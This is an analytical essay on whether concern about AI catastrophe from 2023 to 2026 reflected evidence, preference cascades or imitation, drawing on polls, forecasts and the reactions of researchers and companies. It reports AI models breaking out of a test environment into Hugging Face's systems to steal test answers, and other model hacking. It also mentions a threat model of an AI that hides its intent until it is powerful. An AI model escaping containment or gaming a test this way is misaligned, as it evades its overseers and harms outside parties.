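Some fall in concern would have been reasonable, and the LEAP figures give a rough idea of how much. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance if progress is rapid and a 2% chance if it is slow. Someone who thought these scenarios equally likely would put the overall risk at 6%. If GPT-5's release led her to lower the chance of rapid progress to 30%, her estimate would fall by about a quarter, to 4.4% (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%). An unwinding would require a considerably larger drop, with people who had taken the risk seriously starting to dismiss it.

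Sacks's argument applies mainly to the scenario in which a single company's AI improves itself and suddenly overtakes the rest. Evidence that several companies have similarly capable AI suggests that any one of them is less likely to take over the world with it. But it doesn't show that AI systems are easier to control, and close competition may leave each company less time to make its own system safe.

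GPT-5 was also weaker evidence of a slowdown than its reception suggested. METR measures the length of the software tasks an AI model can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need to do them. GPT-5's result was roughly in line with the trend of previous years. People who were disappointed had hoped for more than that trend implied.

### What the worried experts did next

The best-known worried experts remained worried. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), published the same month as GPT-5, lists estimates from several of them, including 10 to 20% from Hinton, 20% from Bengio and 10 to 25% from Amodei. Five days after GPT-5's release, Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that AGI was probably 5 to 20 years away, the same range he had given in May 2023. In September Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, the top of his earlier range. In October Bengio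 told the Wall Street Journal that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable.

Others changed their predicted dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027 and may go on to destroy humanity. That November he wrote that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his estimate was now around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. The later estimate matters for planning safeguards, but it is a reason to expect less danger overall only if people use the extra years to prepare.

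In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune that he was much more optimistic than before because of technical work at LawZero, a nonprofit he had founded to develop AI systems that have no goals of their own. He was not simply following a change of mood. If that work succeeds, it would be evidence that people can control advanced AI, which would justify lower concern.

These reactions make it unlikely that the most prominent experts' views were fragile, but they are weaker evidence about the people who spoke up later, who would be the most likely to waver if the rise in concern was a cascade. Hundreds of less famous researchers signed the May 2023 statement, and nobody asked them for their estimates just before and just after GPT-5.

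The closest thing to such a survey is a question that LEAP asked the same people twice, first in the summer of 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Respondents forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

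Individual forecasts moved in both directions. About 15% of the 264 respondents raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one level, and 74% stayed within one level of their first answer. The same people answered both times, so a change in who took part cannot explain the rise, although people who had lost interest in AI may have left the panel.

The question was about AI's importance, and someone could expect AI to matter more than electricity and still consider it safe. In the same survey, 57.5% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. But Sacks and Krishnan had argued that powerful systems were further away, so it would be odd for people to expect more from AI and still think GPT-5 had refuted the worries about such systems.

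By the time of the second survey, people also had newer models to consider. When the survey began, the best measured AI system could complete software tasks about an hour and a half long with 80% reliability. The median expert expected that to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Any doubts GPT-5 had raised about the pace of progress had little time to spread before stronger evidence pointed the other way. The response to GPT-5 was therefore a fair test of whether one disappointment would reverse opinion, but it doesn't show what a long series of them would do.

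### The October 2025 statement

Eleven weeks after GPT-5's release, the Future of Life Institute, whose 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause, published a new statement. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable.

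Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did people with no background in AI, such as Prince Harry, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note the signatories' wide ideological range. More than 100,000 people eventually signed. Stated concern therefore became stronger, at least among the signatories, in a year when policymakers were paying less attention to the issue.

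The number of signatories is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, for the same reasons as in 2023. Signatories who expected superintelligence to concentrate power or destroy jobs also had a reason to support the prohibition, even if they didn't fear extinction.

Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, did not sign the 2025 statement, although all three had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023. This does not show that they had become less worried. Amodei had put the risk at 25% a month earlier, and the 2025 statement called on governments to ban what their companies were trying to build. The 2023 statement had called only for the danger to be a priority, which committed the companies to nothing.

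### What the public thought

Polls on AI are worded so differently that only repeated questions can show a trend. The Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, then was 51% in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025. So general worry about AI jumped in the months when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out and the scientists gave their warnings, then hardly changed while governments lost interest.

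People can answer Pew's question with privacy or jobs in mind. YouGov has asked more directly how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race. In April 2023, 46% of American adults were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 43% in mid-2025. That difference is within the normal margin of error for two such polls, so there is no clear sign of a fall.

In October 2025 YouGov, polling for Yahoo News, asked 1,770 American adults how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% said somewhat or very likely. The 43% from a few months earlier came from a question about concern rather than likelihood, so the difference between the two figures doesn't by itself show a surge of fear.

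Words like "somewhat likely" also translate poorly into probabilities. When LEAP asked members of the public for the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, their estimate was 35%, well below the median expert's 62%. Human extinction by 2050 would count as such an event, so its probability can't be higher. Some people who call extinction "somewhat likely" may be thinking of later dates, but it is more plausible that many are expressing unease about AI rather than estimating a probability above one half.

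Some questions also make agreement easy. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that polls on AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. In its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure it is addressed. The statement combines a claim about danger with a request for action, so the result does not show how many people would accept the claim about danger alone. Answers in the same poll also depended on the alternatives offered. Support for banning local data centres was 57% when the alternative was to allow them without AI rules, and 38% when it was to allow them with safety requirements.

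Few voters treated AI as a priority, even if they said they were worried about it. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, without giving them a list. Through 2025, around 1% or fewer named anything related to technology. As with the researchers, people who express concern when a pollster asks about AI may never raise it themselves. In Yahoo's poll, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, so many people valued AI for its daily use while their reasons to fear it were abstract.

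This helps explain how public worry could stay level while the issue became less prominent in policy. A politician who dropped the subject in 2025 was ignoring an issue that made about half the public uneasy but that hardly anyone would have voted on. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, however, 74% of voters thought AI would become a more important political issue.

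## July to December 2026: the warnings return

In the second half of 2026, people voiced much more concern about AI catastrophe, and policymakers paid it much more attention. In July, two AI models broke out of a test, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for ways to slow development. In September, a researcher's resignation led others at these companies to say publicly that AI might kill everyone.

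Such a rush could be a new information cascade, in which people copy one another, and the renewed concern would then be fragile. It could also come from people who had believed this for years and only now said so, which would mean that concern had been firmer all along than it looked. Or it could come from people who had seen new evidence, in which case concern should keep following the evidence.

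### The July incident and the employees' statement

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left their closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models did this to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its work on its most advanced models.

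The incident closely matches the worry Andrew Barto described in 2023, that a system will find whatever best satisfies the objective people gave it. The objective here was a high score, and stealing the answers was one way to get it. Before July, someone could accept Barto's argument and still doubt that a real system would act this way outside a laboratory. The incident is weaker evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe, since the models were only trying to pass a test and the company they broke into stopped them.

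On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement warns of "a real risk" that AI research done by AI systems will speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" such research. One version lists 1,171 signatories, and the total soon passed 1,200. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind.

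The statement did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause and an outside party to support it, but not a pause itself. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so even a very worried employee could think a general agreement was the only useful request.

Some signatories explained their reasons. Dawn Song cited her team's tests showing that AI agents can find and exploit weaknesses in real software. Stephanie Chan wrote that after ten years in AI, she was still surprised every few months by how fast it advanced, even though she kept updating her predictions. Laura Weidinger was more concerned about a race without governance or any assurance that the technology would serve the public. As with the 2023 pause letter, people signed for different reasons, but these reasons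 drew more on their own work than on the views of famous colleagues.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. The Center for AI Safety had given the same purpose for its extinction statement three years earlier. But the 2026 text doesn't mention extinction, so employees who feared extinction could sign without revealing that fear.

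### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his posts and several of the replies.

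Within 90 minutes of that post, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, putting the chance at over 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. The news site Common Dreams also quotes his qualification that "the risk from present models is low".

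Other researchers followed within two days. Anna Wang of Anthropic, previously at Google DeepMind, called the worry "a common sentiment" among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, said many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone, and that his job had been to prevent this. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know what probability to give literal extinction, but thought that at the current pace humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

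Coxon's warning had a far larger audience than earlier ones like it. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, when he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike's post had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's post about leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about a million in its first two days. Coxon's had more than 100 million within days, although Leike was more senior and had said much the same thing.

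Lichtenberg attributes the difference mostly to timing. Most Americans had come to oppose data centres in February and March 2026, so by September many people already distrusted AI companies for other reasons. He also notes that a post can spread because of luck or how the platform ranks it. Neither explanation affects how likely the warning is to be true.

The July incident was much stronger evidence about AI than the resignation, but the resignation seems to have drawn more attention. This fits a remark in the economic literature that people respond more readily to what others do than to what others know. The sudden rise in public attention in September is therefore a poor guide to how much the evidence changed that month.

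### How one voice can release many

Some commentators called the September episode a "preference cascade". The idea comes from the economist Timur Kuran, who in 1989 published a model of how people who hide their views can suddenly reveal them. He soon applied it to that year's revolutions in Eastern Europe, which had surprised almost everyone.

In Kuran's model, people can lose their jobs or standing for speaking honestly, but pretending is unpleasant. Speaking becomes less risky as more people do it, so each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak before they will.

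Suppose ten researchers all privately put the chance of AI catastrophe at 15%. Two of them will say so once one other person has. The other eight are each waiting for a different number of people to speak first, from two up to nine. Nobody is willing to go first, so all ten stay silent, and an outsider might conclude that none of them is worried.

Then one of the two people with a threshold of 1 resigns. She no longer has an employer to offend, so her threshold falls to 0 and she speaks. The other person with a threshold of 1 then speaks too. Two people have now spoken, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten have spoken. The number of people stating concern has risen from zero to ten, although all ten estimates are still 15%.

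| Situation | Thresholds | How many speak |
|---|---|---|
| Before the resignation | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 |
| After the resignation | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| After the resignation, if one person is slightly more cautious | 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 2 |

In the last row, the person with a threshold of 2 has a threshold of 3 instead. The episode ends after two people speak, because nobody else is willing to be third. Outsiders can't see thresholds, so nobody could have predicted which resignation would lead eight more people to speak and which would lead none. Leike's and Sharma's warnings may have had less effect than Coxon's because of differences this small.

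Kuran's model resembles an information cascade, in that one early act can determine what a large group does. But the later acts in a cascade add nothing to what observers know, whereas in Kuran's model each person who speaks discloses a belief she formed earlier, so observers learn something every time. They may still learn far less from ten people who work together and have seen the same evidence than from ten who reached their judgements independently.

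The two kinds of cascade also differ in what could undo them. A small piece of contrary evidence can reverse an information cascade, but it would barely affect the ten researchers, because they didn't become worried by listening to each other. They could fall silent again if speaking became riskier, for example because employers began to punish it, but they would be just as worried as before.

### Did anyone's estimate change?

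If people were disclosing old beliefs in September, the probabilities they gave should match those they gave earlier. If new evidence had changed their minds, the probabilities should have changed too, and people should be able to name that evidence.

| Person | Before September 2026 | From September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% in public, for AI taking over or wiping out humanity | 10% is a reasonable estimate for extinction |
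| Paul Christiano | 20% that most people die within ten years of powerful AI, 46% that humanity irreversibly ruins its future in that time (2023) | "Meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term |
| Dario Amodei | 25% that things go "really, really badly" (September 2025) | Called for a slowdown, without a new figure |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | Supported a slowdown, without a new figure |
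| Evan Hubinger | – | Over 10% for extinction within ten years |
| Neel Nanda | – | At least 10% for extinction |

Of these six, only Hinton has comparable figures for both periods. He told the BBC on 9 September that 10% was reasonable, the bottom of the range he had used for years. This slightly favours the explanation that the six were disclosing views they already held rather than changing them. But he may have been judging Hubinger's figure rather than giving his own, and his public figure already makes allowance for less worried colleagues.

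Hubinger's and Nanda's figures would not have stood out in an anonymous survey. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 41% of researchers gave extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at least a 10% chance within 100 years. Hubinger's figure is more alarming than most of those because it covers only ten years. But many respondents could have written in 2026 that AI had a 10% chance of ending humanity without changing their 2023 estimates.

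The best evidence that views changed comes from Christiano. He said that he "now" saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). On 9 September he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. He also wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*).

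Even Christiano need not have changed his 2023 estimates, which covered the ten years after powerful AI arrives. If he came to expect powerful AI much sooner, he could think the next few years far more dangerous without changing either figure.

The July incident might also justify a change in people's estimates that is too small to show up in the round numbers they give. Suppose a researcher thinks advanced AI is equally likely to be hard to control or manageable, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 18% in the first case and 2% in the second. Her overall estimate is 10%. If an incident like July's was twice as likely if AI is hard to control as if it is manageable, the odds that it is hard to control rise from even to 2 to 1. Her estimate becomes ⅔ × 18% + ⅓ × 2%, or a little under 13%, which she might well still report as "about 10%".

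### Imitation, disclosure and new evidence

The researchers at AI companies probably did not form an information cascade in September. A cascade usually starts with people who seem well informed, and people who know less follow them. Here the junior person spoke first, much as in the Sanhedrin. He was a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining, and Hubinger, the head of alignment science at the same company, confirmed what he said. Hubinger had studied the danger full-time and could have learned little about it from a resignation.

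The replies also differed more than one would expect if people were copying. Coxon accused Anthropic of acting irresponsibly, while Hubinger believed it was trying its best. Wolfe declined to give a probability. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", which suggests he compared it with what he already knew.

Much of what they wrote describes beliefs they already held. Wang and Turner reported what their colleagues thought, and Hubinger wrote "we really do". Coxon's remark about the press directly describes preference falsification, though in other people, whom he didn't name. They had hidden less than this might suggest, since Amodei had put the chance of disaster at 25% a year before and hundreds of researchers had signed the extinction statement in 2023. Many of their colleagues had also signed the July statement, which made it safer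 to express worry about control. The change in September was that people who still worked at these companies used the word "extinction" and gave numbers without softening them.

The Institute for Security and Technology's confidential survey of national-security experts closed eight weeks before Coxon resigned, and it suggests that concern was already widespread among specialists. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 57% of the 42 people who answered the survey's cybersecurity questions expected AI to favour attackers over defenders in the near term.

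New evidence explains the events of July better than those of September. The employees' statement came soon after OpenAI disclosed the incident, to which Nolan attributes widespread alarm in the industry. In June Anthropic had also reported that its Claude models were writing most of the company's code, which made the prospect of AI improving AI less hypothetical. David Krueger, who founded the AI nonprofit Evitable, guessed that several things had contributed to a general unease among many signatories.

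Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, gives a similar account in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. He cites the Hugging Face incident and an Anthropic report that people had tried to use Claude for research that could help them build biological weapons. He adds that concern builds on itself as more scientists give warnings, more people see firsthand what AI can do, and more of them talk about it. The scientists' warnings and firsthand experience involve evidence, but someone who worries only because her friends do has learned very little about AI.

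Disclosure and updating can also happen together, because evidence that raises a researcher's estimate of the danger will probably make her speak sooner. Someone whose estimate rose from 8% to 12% in July might have kept quiet until Coxon's resignation, then written the same post as a colleague who had been at 12% for years. Readers could distinguish the two only by their earlier estimates, which most of the people who spoke in September had not published.

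Imitation is more plausible among the wider public, since most of the people who saw Coxon's post could not judge his claim for themselves. Lichtenberg suggests that the episode may have been partly an "availability cascade", a term from Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for a belief that seems increasingly plausible because people keep hearing it. An availability cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience is not evidence for or against Coxon's claim.

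The warning came from a fairly small group, however many people repeated it. Zeteo listed nine researchers and executives who spoke out within about three days, several of them colleagues at Anthropic. If the errors in their judgements have a correlation of 0.5, the nine judgements provide only as much evidence as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5), or 1.8, independent ones. The list also leaves out everyone at these companies who disagreed or said nothing. Some of them may have stayed silent because it had become awkward to say that the danger was small, which would be preference falsification in the opposite direction.

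### The charge of marketing

Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible public-relations mistake or deliberate "fear marketing", because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Such a warning could serve as marketing because a company that says its product might become powerful enough to end humanity is also saying that the product is very powerful.

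Drake Thomas, who worked at Anthropic, replied that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. He promised that "it's not galaxy brained marketing". Saying so required no sacrifice, and Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would really part with the money once the shares were on sale. Coxon sacrificed more by resigning, and he accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, which is hard to explain as marketing for the company.

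Hubinger's post is also hard to explain as advertising. A marketing department might want investors to hear that the technology is powerful, but it would be unlikely to add that the company has no plan for controlling it. This makes a commercial motive less likely but doesn't rule it out, since the post could have helped Anthropic by making its staff seem honest.

The suspicion grew stronger when the heads of the companies joined in. On the weekend of 12 September, Amodei published an essay that called for deliberately slowing the development of the most advanced AI. Within a day, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, republished from The Conversation, asked whether this was a safety measure or a "strategic retreat". An agreement to slow down could protect the leading companies from competitors that were catching up. China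 called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

Each company's best choice depends on the others', which is a simpler explanation for their quick agreement than another information cascade. Martin compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off holding back but neither wants to do so alone. Once Amodei had offered to slow down if others did, his rivals could support the idea without giving up much, even if they had learned nothing new about the danger.

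Investors did not treat the calls as good news, and AI stocks fell that week. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale. Anthropic's sale went ahead on 19 November and was the largest IPO ever (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Investors may have bought the shares despite the warnings, so the sale's success doesn't show that the warnings were marketing.

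Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports that some industry leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Their objection and the marketing charge both concern the motives or competence of companies. Neither would be much evidence about the probability of catastrophe, which has to be judged from what AI systems can do and how well people can control them.

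Others thought the public was panicking over a misunderstanding. Axios points out that inside an AI company, "10%" can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented. Outsiders hear it as they would hear an engineer say that one aircraft in ten will crash. The engineer's figure would be based on tests and past accidents, but there have been no human extinctions on which to base an estimate. Still, great uncertainty is not reassuring when the possible loss is this large. People would also refuse to board a new kind of aircraft if its designers were unsure whether it would crash.

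### What the polls found

A Politico poll taken within days of Coxon's resignation asked Americans about the risk that AI could destroy humanity. A third of respondents called it moderate, 20% seriously high and 17% almost certain, according to Anadolu Agency's Turkish report, *Anket*. Those figures add up to about 70%. The agency's English report, published in The Express Tribune as *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), gives the total as about two thirds, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure from the same day. In all of these reports, a clear majority saw a substantial risk.

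Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of American adults were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The total of 73% is far above the 43% who told YouGov in mid-2025 that they were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing the end of the human race. Some of the gap probably reflects a real increase, but nobody can say how much, because different pollsters asked the two questions and "could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than "cause the end".

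In Quinnipiac's new poll, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. That was little changed from March, so there is little sign of a September effect on this question. The result suggests that the events of the summer did not make Americans more negative about AI in general, perhaps because so many were negative already. But people can become more afraid of extinction without changing their minds about chatbots at work.

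Asked which concerned them more, 52% of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. AI researchers and national-security specialists had given similar answers in earlier surveys. But a poll for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* on 18 September found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, so evidently many people have both fears.

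Support for stopping AI depended heavily on which alternatives pollsters offered. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI had become good enough and that developers should suspend work on it to reduce the risks. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Many people who say they want a halt may therefore choose a slowdown when a poll offers one.

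*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from 2026, each with a differently worded question. The share who said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%. Democrats were more concerned than Republicans in the polls that reported results by party. In one of the later polls, eight in ten adults thought the government should make it a priority to protect workers and keep AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). That question combines two very different fears, job losses and loss of control.

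Researchers also seem to favour a slower pace. In the survey that Sandle reported on 7 November, a majority supported slowing or stopping. AI Impacts' 2022 survey had already shown that unease extended beyond a small group of safety campaigners, at least in private, although Sandle writes that the new result suggests this is a recent change.

The November result also doesn't show that researchers had become more worried. A researcher who has put the risk at 5% for years might come to support a slowdown because the July incident showed that companies were less prepared than she had assumed, or because the companies' own leaders had made a slowdown seem possible. To find out whether researchers' private estimates rose in 2026, someone would have to ask a similar sample the same question AI Impacts asked in 2022 and 2023.

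### What governments did

Politicians responded quickly. Within about two days of Coxon's resignation, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, proposed a ban on superintelligence and arranged a briefing for his colleagues. No earlier resignation had brought such a response from both sides of American politics.

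The Trump administration at first rejected a slowdown. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", although he also said that the country could have guardrails. Both arguments are about competition and don't depend on the danger being small.

On 29 September Trump and the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, not only systems that outperform people. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

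California's SB 1047 would have made outside audits compulsory from 2026, but the governor vetoed it. Two years later, a federal government that had tried to discourage state AI laws was asking for something similar, though without legal force. AI safety had become much more prominent in the policy of an administration whose vice president had told the Paris summit that he was not there to talk about it.

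The United States and China also began to discuss the subject. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control".

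Talks like these fit the view that governments kept quiet in 2025 because of competition rather than disbelief. But governments give up almost nothing by agreeing in principle. Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement.

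The companies' proposals became more specific over the autumn. Amodei's essay had asked them to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops, and both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company could pass each one only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. The Next Web describes the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

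Such limits need a measure of ability. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies toward reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text.

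## What could reverse the concern from here

By December 2026, people were voicing more concern about AI catastrophe than in 2025 and governments were giving it more attention, so both could fall a long way. A fall would be an unwinding only if it went well beyond what new evidence justified. Some likely causes of a fall, such as a few years without a disaster, provide almost no evidence about the danger, while others, such as a proven way to control very capable AI, ought to lower everyone's estimate of it.

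### A few quiet years

Suppose someone puts 50% on the view that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years, spread evenly over the decade, and 50% on the view that there is no risk. Three years then pass without a catastrophe. The chance of that was 97% under the first view, since three of the ten percentage points fell in those years, and 100% under the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the first view falls from 50% to 0.97/(0.97 + 1), or about 49%.

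Ten quiet years would lower it only to 47%. Someone who says in 2029 that the warnings must have been wrong because nothing has happened would be relying on an outcome that both views predicted.

Estimates with a fixed deadline fall faster because less time remains, even when people's view of the yearly risk barely changes. This person's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe within the decade started at 5% and falls to about 3.6% after three quiet years, almost entirely for this reason. If a pollster then asked her about the next ten years instead, and the yearly risk had not changed, she would say 4.9%.

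Many people who fear AI catastrophe expect it only from systems much more capable than today's. If no such system exists during the three years, the lack of a catastrophe is no evidence against their view.

Policy salience could still drop a lot over two or three uneventful years, as the issue-attention cycle predicts, and stated concern and public worry could fall with it as newspapers moved on. Private estimates should hardly change, because the evidence from those years would justify a shift of about one percentage point. If stated concern halved, the likely cause would therefore be lost interest or imitation.

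The result is different if a theory predicts smaller accidents first. Suppose a serious incident, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes, has a 40% chance of happening each year if AI is hard to control and a 20% chance if it is manageable. The probability of three years without an incident would then be 0.6³, or 22%, if AI is hard to control and 0.8³, or 51%, if it is manageable. After three such years, someone who started with a 50% estimate that AI is hard to control should lower it to 30%, so a sharp fall in concern would be reasonable.

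Recent months have not been quiet. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (Veiga, 2026) lists Anthropic's disclosure, also in July, of hacking by three of its models. Security experts told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the incidents called for tighter oversight, not panic.

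How much such incidents should matter depends on one's theory of how AI could cause a catastrophe. If the main danger is an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to win, we should expect few early accidents. Someone who holds that theory shouldn't be reassured by a quiet period or treat clumsy break-ins as strong evidence for it.

### If a famous scientist recants

Concern could also fall if one of the best-known people who gave the warnings took them back. The effect on other people should depend on what else they know.

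Suppose two people both treat a famous scientist's warning as evidence that multiplies the odds of serious danger by four. Without the warning, a follower with no evidence of his own would put the odds at 1 to 4, and a researcher with separate evidence would put them at 4 to 1. The table gives the probability each assigns to serious danger.

| | While the warning stands | If the scientist says her reasons were mistaken | If she also offers equally strong evidence for the opposite view |
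|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Researcher with separate evidence | 94% | 80% | 50% |

If a scientist who had warned of AI catastrophe withdrew her reasons, stated concern could fall a lot or a little, depending on how many other signatories had relied on her judgment. Suppose people sign warnings when they think serious danger is at least as likely as not. Those who had relied on her could fall below that threshold and refuse to sign again, while researchers with enough evidence of their own would still sign. Public worry would probably fall as well, since most people can't judge the technical arguments and have to trust somebody.

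The researcher's evidence has to be separate, though. Bengio adopted Hinton's argument about digital systems, so he should lower his estimate too if Hinton found a flaw in it, but he would have no reason to if Hinton just grew tired of the subject.

A recantation might deserve more weight than the original warning, because a scientist who has staked her reputation on a claim for years has strong reasons to keep defending it. Giving it up suggests that she has found something important, but observers would need to know what it was. They would learn very little if she took a job at an AI company and stopped discussing the risk, but a published test that refutes her old argument would give everyone evidence.

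A single recantation would probably matter less now than in 2023. Since then, Evan Hubinger, Neel Nanda and others who work on the problem every day have given their own estimates of the risk. Their reasons overlap with those of Hinton and Bengio, so the estimates are not fully independent, but a reader who doubted Hinton could now consult other specialists.

### Evidence that AI is less dangerous

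A lasting halt in AI progress would justify a large fall in concern, as would safety methods that kept working as models became more capable. Either kind of technical evidence should first lower private estimates among the people who follow the research, and later lower the other three quantities.

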